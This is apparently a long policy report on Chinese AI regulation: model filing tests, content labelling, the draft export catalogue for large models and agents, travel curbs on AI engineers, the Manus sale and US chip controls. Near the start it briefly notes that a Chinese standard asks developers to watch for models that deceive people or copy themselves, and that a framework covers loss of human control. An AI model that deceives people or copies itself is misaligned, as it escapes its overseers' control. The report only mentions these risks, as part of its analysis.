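The company first tests its own service, or hires an assessor to do so, and writes up the results. It sends this self-assessment to the CAC's office in its province with an application form, user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and ask the model questions through test accounts. If they are satisfied, they forward the application to the central CAC, which reviews it again and may ask for changes. If the application succeeds, the service receives a filing number, which the company must display, and the CAC publishes the service's name. The company describes the algorithm itself in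 a separate filing.

An app that calls a model already on the CAC's list needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Local offices registered 105 such apps in 2024. The technical rules require companies that build on someone else's model to choose one that has completed the filing, which rules out American models for public products in China.

### What the assessment measures

The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, set the pass marks in a technical document published in February 2024. A national standard with a similar purpose followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items from the final training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

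To test the model's output, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Two further sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

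The same document calls for developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test questions or pass mark for these risks. A model can therefore get a filing number without anyone having measured the abilities that most worry foreign safety institutes, so a filing is weak evidence that the developer tested for them.

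### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and a voluntary framework

Since 1 September 2025, providers of public AI services have also had to label AI-generated content. They must add a visible or audible notice for users and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-generated. Users may ask for a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Tencent and ByteDance have both sets of duties because they make AI generators and run social platforms. These rules require almost nothing of a laboratory without a public product.

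The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes the statute's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It places no specific duty on developers. The amendments matter more for their penalties, which rise to 10 million yuan for the most serious security failures. These penalties apply to every "network operator", a term broad enough to cover a state laboratory that runs its own servers.

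The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers catastrophic risks more fully. The revised version includes loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is not binding, so no developer can lose its filing number for ignoring it. It is still somewhat useful for safety cooperation, because an engineer who wants to study such risks with foreigners can cite it as official recognition of those risks.

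China has no general AI law. The government promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan replaced the bill with a looser commitment to legislate. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. If those standards became binding and began at training, they would apply to laboratories and unreleased models that the 2023 measures do not cover. Given the earlier delays, the timing is uncertain.

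### Announcement No. 48

China has kept an export catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies since 2001. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and need a licence to export a restricted one. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list, which gave it a say in the sale.

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies. Their *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, lists 23 in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

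The annex defines a restricted large model by three tests, and meeting any one is enough. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the annex by item number, gives them as follows:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training;
- the model ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

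The controls concern the technology behind such a model, which for a developer means the weights, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the know-how needed to reproduce the model.

The compute test uses the same figure as an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, and it is probably the hardest of the three for a Chinese model to meet. Most large Chinese models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network works on each token, or fragment of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. DeepSeek published the figures for its V3 model of December 2024, which had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time:

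6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the 10^26-operation threshold. Even a model with 100 billion active parameters would need some 167 trillion training tokens to reach it, eleven times as many as V3. Reinforcement learning after the main training run adds to the total, and by 2026 it can add a great deal. But a developer can pass 2 trillion parameters long before it passes 10^26 operations. The parameter test is also easier to avoid, since a company can build a model with 1.9 trillion.

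The third test, ranking, requires no disclosure from the company, but its result can change from week to week. A model may be in the top ten when its maker signs a licence and drop out a month later. Different leaderboards also produce different top tens, which gives officials some discretion over borderline models.

The draft's data rules apply to models of any size. A company could not export a model that it trained on "core data" and then offered as a service. China's Data Security Law uses that term for data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. A model trained on "important data", a broader and less sensitive class, would be restricted. The draft also restricts agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, if they pass certain performance thresholds, which Rong (2026) lists in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The restrictions would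 cover an agent that can split a job into at least 20 steps and meets accuracy targets, a system that coordinates 60 agents at once, and a system that chooses reliably among 200 outside tools. High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be prohibited.

### AI cyber tools

The strictest rules on a safety risk concern hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such code generators could be used against critical infrastructure, or endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them. The stated aim was to keep AI under human control.

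The distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but it is harder to apply to general models, which can do both jobs. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered the draft alongside the release of a downloadable Zhipu model. The spokesperson did not explain whether a general model with strong hacking skills would count as a cyber tool. If it did, the exemptions for open weights would mean little for the best coding models. Otherwise, the ban would stop a company from selling a specialised hacking program but let it publish a general model that can do much of the same work.

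### Services, foreign servers and open weights

The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the spokesperson's answers, which Xinhuanet also carried, the rules on model exports do not cover API calls, apps, websites, online software or lightweight versions on users' own devices, even when the underlying model is restricted. A company in Brazil, for example, could still use a restricted model through its maker's servers in China.

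The licensing rules cover installing the model on servers abroad. A developer can get an automatic licence to deploy it on its own overseas cloud, where the risk is "relatively controllable". This favours platform companies such as Alibaba, which has data centres in many countries. A start-up that rents foreign servers, or wants to install a closed model on a customer's premises, may need an ordinary licence.

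An ordinary export licence takes longer to get. Under rules dating from 2009, an exporter applies to the provincial commerce authority, which has 30 working days to decide. Until the authority issues a letter of intent, the exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party or make a binding commitment. A company that wanted to lend an unreleased model to a foreign testing institute could face the same requirements. China's regulations on technology trade also count technical services as exports, so a Chinese engineer could need a licence to give detailed advice to a foreign laboratory.

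Open-weight models get much lighter treatment. Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. For new open releases, the ministry promises automatic licences, which it would approve almost as soon as a company reports the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases. Automatic licences would also cover Chinese-run computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would get further help with technology sharing and joint rule-making.

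The open-source provisions are milder than developers had reason to fear. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites two people involved who said that, before the draft appeared, the commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign users' ability to download model weights. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes lawyers who took part in the discussions as saying that many of the companies' concerns had shaped the published text. The account has an interest in reassuring the industry, but the outcome resembles the CAC's retreat over its draft measures in 2023.

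### The registration duty and what followed

One part of the announcement applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register on the commerce ministry's online system before exporting any listed technology, including exports already under way. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put a foreign party in control of the technology's owner, and any other case the ministry specifies. This includes takeovers like Meta's attempted purchase of the agent company Manus. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is listed and, if it is, give the ministry the recipient's details, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

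According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Registration notifies the ministry and is not a licence, although *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which uses the word "approval", make it sound like a ruling in the companies' favour. The registrations show that the two companies treated publishing weights as a form of licensing to foreign users. The ministry now learns of such releases in advance, which it had no general power to require before.

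The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked. Their two previous revisions took roughly six and twelve months from draft to final text. At a similar pace, the new catalogue would come out in 2027. Until then, the registration duty would continue and the thresholds could change.

### Which models and developers are most exposed

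The ministry has not named any models, and Token Runner declined to guess. Rong named some, and published parameter counts make several cases fairly clear.

| Model | Parameters | Test met | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Published weights are outside the rules |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | Above 2 trillion | Parameters | Open version is outside the rules; unpublished technology is not |
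| ERNIE 5.0, Baidu | Above 2 trillion | Parameters | Closed, so overseas deployment is controlled |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten, by Rong's reading | Published weights are outside the rules |

The figure for Kimi K3 comes from Science and Technology Daily. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters and reports that ByteDance is developing a model with several trillion, but elsewhere it wrongly attributes an Anthropic model to OpenAI. If Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max is as large as its predecessor, it also meets the parameter test. Successors to DeepSeek-V4-Pro will probably meet the ranking test if they are competitive at all, whatever their size. Whether Tencent's Hy4 and MiniMax's M4 qualify may depend on their rankings at release.

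State laboratories are the least exposed to either set of rules. They release most of their work as papers or open models, and few of those models are large enough or rank high enough to be covered. For state-aligned developers, the main risk is the data rules. A company that trains a model on sensitive material from ministries or state enterprises could be barred from ever exporting it, however small the model. Since these developers sell mostly in China, the commercial loss would be modest.

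Platform companies have the heaviest formal duties. Their public products need filing numbers and labels, and their closed flagship models would need licences to be installed on foreign customers' servers. They also have large legal departments and established contacts with the ministries, and Alibaba and Tencent can use the concession on deployment through their clouds abroad.

Independent developers face fewer formal restrictions but depend more on how officials use their discretion. Moonshot and DeepSeek built their foreign following on open releases, and their best models are the ones most likely to rank in the top ten. The draft would require an automatic licence for each such release. As long as the ministry grants these licences at once, the companies only have to fill in a form. If it began to delay or refuse them, the companies would lose a way to reach foreign users that the platform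 companies could more easily replace with their own cloud services.

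## Government action on staff, deals and data

Export rules cover technology that leaves China as model weights or under a licence. Know-how can also leave when an engineer changes jobs, a foreign company buys a start-up, or users paste documents into a chatbot. In 2026 the Chinese government acted on all three. It published some of its decisions, but evidence of the measures that matter most to meetings with foreigners comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

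### Permission to travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that relayed Bloomberg's later reporting, dates the practice to the start of the year. It may be older at DeepSeek, since Carnegie's 2025 history cited reports of staff handing in their passports.

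On 28 September, Bloomberg reported a wider requirement. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), government agencies had begun telling the founders of well-known start-ups and the heads of strategically important AI companies about new limits. Some executives in AI and chipmaking, whose work officials consider critical to national security, now needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for a short trip. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives. Officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list.

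All of this came from unnamed people, and the accounts cite no published notice. The same sources said the measure is not a blanket travel ban. Bloomberg could not establish whether the families of all restricted specialists face the same rule. The accounts omit how many people are on the list, which office decides and how long an answer takes.

The reported aim is to keep technology and know-how from reaching the United States. The rule for relatives may help indirectly, because an engineer whose family stays in China has a strong reason to return. In October, Newtalk relayed a similar guess that officials want to stop whole families from leaving. If so, the rule could make officials more willing to approve the engineer's own trip, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

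### The exit rules of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the decree that set the exit rules in force since 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of the decree's 19 articles cover matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that handle paperwork.

Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in the translation published by Sinocism, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving China who have broken rules on export control or technology trade in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed term, while the article's other bans last from six months to three years. The authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing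 so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily apply to an AI engineer, because the ban itself is based on technological security.

Commentators disagree about how broadly the article applies. Newtalk treats the rules as the legal basis for the curbs on AI staff. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, thinks the article allows exit bans even where nobody has broken a specific law such as the export rules. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly. They think the decree creates no new system of exit approval, and that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading because a ban requires a violation, so it would not cover an engineer or an executive's child who has broken no rule.

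The travel permission that Bloomberg described therefore probably rests on something else, perhaps the older Exit and Entry Administration Law. That law lets central departments stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security, even without a prior offence. Officials may also have copied the system for public employees, whose employers keep their passports and approve private trips. Song and Guan distinguish such internal procedures from a formal exit ban, which immigration officers enforce at the border. Under an internal procedure, an engineer who travelled without approval might get through the airport but face trouble at work later. The press accounts do not make clear which system applies to private companies.

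The published rules may also make engineers who are not on any list cautious. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to set clear limits on what staff may share. If the draft export catalogue takes effect, an engineer who gives a foreign institute detailed advice without a required licence could risk an exit ban.

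Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the rules "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said only actual cases would show outsiders how widely China applies them, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. Asia Times (2026) described one aim as stopping experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries subject to export controls.

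### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

Chinese engineers founded the AI agent company Manus, which moved its base from China to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. On paper, an American company was buying a Singaporean one.

The Chinese government treated Meta's purchase of Manus as an export of Chinese technology. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said publicly that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and investment abroad. In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, though the only evidence for this is press reports cited by CISTEC. In April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. Newtalk reports that Meta has since begun separating the two companies'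 operations and data systems, which confirms that the order had force.

Beijing had little direct power over Meta but considerable power over the people Meta was paying for. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in its team, which is less useful to a buyer in California if the chief executive can't leave China. A developer that moves its headquarters abroad therefore remains subject to state control as long as its founders, their families or its earlier research are still in China. This makes moving abroad a less effective way for a start-up to gain more freedom to work with foreign safety institutes.

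According to InternetUA, Beijing also took steps after the Manus deal to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Newtalk notes that there is no evidence that the Manus case led directly to the travel restrictions on specialists and their families.

### Pressure on offshore holding companies

When a start-up's parent is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, control of the whole group can change hands abroad without any change to the mainland company register. That makes it harder for Chinese officials to notice a sale in time to stop it.

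StepFun dismantled this structure in April 2026, the same month as the Manus order. WireScreen says Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before a possible Hong Kong listing. Among the five leading start-ups, only MiniMax seems settled with a foreign parent.

WireScreen attributes the change to regulatory pressure but cites no published order. Official documents are consistent with this explanation. On 1 June the State Council issued rules on outbound investment, which took effect a month later. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, describe them as the first administrative regulation to deal systematically with Chinese investors' activities abroad. Song and Guan treat these rules, the exit decree and a tax notice on offshore trusts as parts of one policy to standardise cross-border activity. Such rules can make an offshore structure more costly to keep without ordering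 a company to close it.

Companies may also have had commercial reasons, since StepFun and Moonshot were both reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. A listing there does not require a mainland parent, though. Zhipu listed without a Cayman company, and MiniMax listed with one a day later. Pressure from regulators is therefore probably part of the explanation, but its form and strength are unknown.

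The direct effect on safety cooperation is small, because the engineers and most of the model development are in China under either structure. But foreign investors may lose influence, and they are among the few outsiders who could press a start-up to publish test results. The state can also see more clearly who is investing.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its model, Claude. The company accused seven Chinese companies (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime) of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

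*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, about four-fifths. Moonshot had about 23 million between May and July, and DeepSeek had more than 12.1 million within 14 days in July.

Anthropic alleged that over ten days Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send almost 300,000 customer requests, most of them to Claude Opus, and showed the answers to users of its Kimi service. The accounts appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan, according to Lin (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Moonshot also allegedly kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about this.

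The report's examples included confidential information from Chinese companies. An engineer at a large state-owned company used Kimi to build an internal system and gave it several Chinese companies' code, along with working access credentials, all of which reached Claude, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek allegedly selected certain users of third-party coding assistants and forwarded their requests, which included an employee's documents about a Chinese technology company's internal AI project.

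About two weeks later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating both companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator had summoned all seven companies, but Jing Yang, one of the article's two reporters, wrote that it quickly focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, relayed reports that CAC staff had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was. Officials reportedly feared that military, police and company data had reached an American firm in breach of Chinese data rules. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that other Chinese AI companies then began their own audits.

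Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about Anthropic's allegation, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Neither company had commented publicly on the inquiry by 22 September, when Stan reported that it was still open and that the CAC had not decided on any penalty. Stan had not verified The Information's account.

The Chinese government publicly defended the companies against a related charge. On 8 September, American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies said that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. Beijing can deny that distillation is theft and still object to Chinese data going to an American company. If the reports of the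 inquiry are right, the CAC probably did not know that the companies were forwarding users' requests, whatever other agencies knew about distillation.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its head of threat research told Bloomberg that it also uses distillation to improve its own models. A regulator's inquiry does not prove the allegation, but it does show that Liang's control of DeepSeek's votes does not protect the company from questioning. The CAC's apparent interest in exposed secrets is a simpler explanation than favouritism towards platform companies, which Alibaba's much larger volume might suggest. The inquiry does not seem to have stopped DeepSeek's foreign business. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their export registration in October, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

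The case matters for incident reporting because useful reports of misuse often include what the user typed. After September, a Chinese developer that sent such a transcript to a foreign institute would have to worry about data rules, even if its purpose was safety. It could first remove names and company details, or share only a description of the attack and the test that reveals it.

### Are staff at private companies freer to meet foreigners?

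Private ownership once gave AI staff more freedom to travel. Citing Bloomberg, the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists, staff at state enterprises and some of their families. Private companies were largely outside this system, so a DeepSeek engineer could accept an invitation without the clearance that the director of a state laboratory needed.

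Much of that advantage has gone for leading staff, though it may survive for less prominent engineers. Bloomberg named DeepSeek alongside Alibaba, so a founder's voting power does not seem to exempt a company. Seniority also matters at state laboratories. Song and Guan explain that whether someone counts as a public official depends mainly on their post and duties, so managers are more likely than junior scientists to face formal approval rules.

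Employees of state laboratories may even find it easier to attend official meetings. They can use a familiar procedure, and the approving office has a clear reason to approve a safety dialogue that the government supports. A start-up engineer may have to apply under unpublished rules to officials who worry mainly about leaks. But a less prominent start-up engineer probably still has more freedom to take part in a private technical exchange.

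The curbs apply to leaving China, so Chinese staff can still meet foreigners at conferences in Shanghai or Beijing, or by video call if the content is not controlled. Staff may also get approval to travel, since Bloomberg's sources described a permission system, not a general ban. Both points weaken the claim that Beijing has cut its private AI companies off from foreign researchers, but they do not show how often officials approve requests or whether engineers hold back from asking.

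Meetings in China carry a different risk, this time for the visitors. Article 5 of the exit and entry rules lets officials refuse entry to foreigners on China's countermeasures and entity lists. Chong also pointed to the American political analyst Min Zin, whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June. The US government calls the detention improper, and the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case has no known link to AI, but some researchers may prefer to meet in Singapore or Geneva. Chinese participants would need permission to travel there.

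The evidence for these cases varies a good deal:

| Case | Official record | Unnamed people or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for AI staff, 2026 | None cited | Bloomberg's sources |
| Approval for some spouses and children | None cited | Bloomberg's sources |
| Exit rules, September 2026 | State Council decree | Not needed |
| Manus | Ministry review and order to cancel the sale | Exit ban on the chief executive |
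| Offshore structures | Outbound investment rules; no known order to dismantle | Pressure on particular companies |
| CAC inquiry | None cited | The Information's sources |

There is less evidence for the travel curbs than the number of articles suggests. Newtalk, InternetUA and iNews24 all repeat a single Bloomberg investigation with several unnamed sources. Most coverage of the CAC inquiry likewise goes back to The Information. People who discuss Chinese security measures have good reason to stay anonymous, and the reports fit the passport stories of 2025 and the official action over Manus. Leading staff at private companies therefore probably need approval to travel.

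The reports are much weaker evidence of differences between companies. Journalists name the companies their readers know, so a lack of reports about Tencent, ByteDance or MiniMax does not mean that their staff travel freely. Ranking developers by their staff's freedom to travel would require the number of requests and refusals at each company, which the Chinese government has not published.

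## US chip controls and restriction lists: who gets compute and who may be worked with

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China limits imports of the chips that Washington allows, so both governments influence how much compute Chinese developers can get. The US government also keeps lists of Chinese organisations, and these lists affect what foreign laboratories may share with them.

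### American controls and Chinese import limits

Most of the debate over chip controls in 2026 was about the H200, made by the American market leader, Nvidia. It is not Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip matches it for training. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Washington has approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collects a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still barred.

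In July a senior commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

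Beijing had already slowed the trade. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

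The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-card H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or about 37,000 dollars a card. At that price, 2.4 billion dollars would buy about 65,000 cards, and at half the price, 130,000. Sales before the summer were tiny, so either Nvidia has not booked most of the stored chips as sales to China, the chips came by another route, or the count is too high. The claim that Beijing is holding back a large stock is more likely to be right than the 600,000 figure.

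In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had also told data centre projects that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. A state laboratory or telecom operator that builds with public funds therefore has much less choice of hardware than ByteDance.

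Prices reflect both governments' limits. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an H200 server, three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could avoid much of this by renting chips abroad. A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, without the chips ever entering China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres run by foreign companies, according to iNews24. For nearly twenty years the US government did not treat supplying cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives passed a bill to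 change this in January 2026, but it also needed approval from the Senate and the president.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, closed part of the gap in 2026. On 31 May it confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month lapse in enforcement before that, though Trump officials disputed that any gap had existed. In mid-November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for H200 sales to China.

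The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out two main changes. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent. They also need one, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800:

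12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

A data centre would reach the threshold with a little over 300 Blackwell chips. DeepSeek trained its 2024 V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips with the same rating as the H200, about 2.7 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers the training of a large model but allows smaller jobs. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule simply by dividing a big cluster between two buildings.

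Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is uncertain how strictly BIS will apply this. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and the public can comment until 19 January. Days before the rule came out, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up an enforcement drive that Trump had ordered against chip smuggling.

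Without waiting for the rule's details, banks and funds slowed or paused four loans worth 7.8 billion dollars to Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). No borrower had reported a cancelled deal. Alibaba said that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

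### What is known about each developer's compute

No Chinese developer publishes a full count of its chips. The best figures come from licences, orders and unnamed sources, and they mostly cover the platform companies.

| Developer | Reported compute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Tencent | US licences for up to 100,000 H200s each; first deliveries in August | Number installed |
| "Several major" internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | Names |
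| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | More than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards on order | Split between them; deliveries |
| DeepSeek | Permission to buy some H200s | Number |
| Moonshot AI | Alleged use of Blackwells in South-East Asia | Number; confirmation |
| Zhipu | Trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend | Size of the cluster |
| China Telecom | Trained Xing4.1-Preview on Chinese chips | Size of the cluster |

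*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives the licence figures and reports that most of each allowance must stay outside the mainland. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker card that Nvidia may sell to China without special permission. The three companies' order would cost more than 35 billion dollars at list price, or nearly 12,000 dollars a card.

Ten thousand H200s are a useful but modest stock. At a third of their advertised speed, they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in under two weeks, but they would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in China's draft export catalogue.

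### Domestic chips go first to state-backed users

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the state-backed chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC's advanced production lines cannot meet demand, so whoever allocates their output influences which developers can train on Chinese hardware. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, Huawei had access to up to 70 per cent of SMIC's capacity. Other Chinese chip designers compete for the rest.

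The government is involved in allocating chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Paul Triolo expects SMIC to expand and officials to work with SMIC, Huawei and other designers to divide the new capacity. He does not describe how they would choose between customers, so it is unclear whether a ministry can overrule Huawei's commercial preferences.

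Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the conference. It links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips to work almost like one very large computer. Each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, and Huawei makes up for this by using more chips and connecting them with fast links. The full system fills 160 cabinets and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei's own Pangu team, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, state enterprises and laboratories that need an entirely Chinese system. He does not expect independent developers with a dependable supply of Nvidia chips to be among them.

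This forecast reflects customer demand as well as official decisions. Practitioners at the conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor. In 2025, according to MERICS, Huawei's software still crashed often, and DeepSeek judged the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. A start-up that could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips had little reason to wait for Huawei's Atlas systems. For telecom operators, however, Chinese rules and political expectations make Huawei the natural choice.

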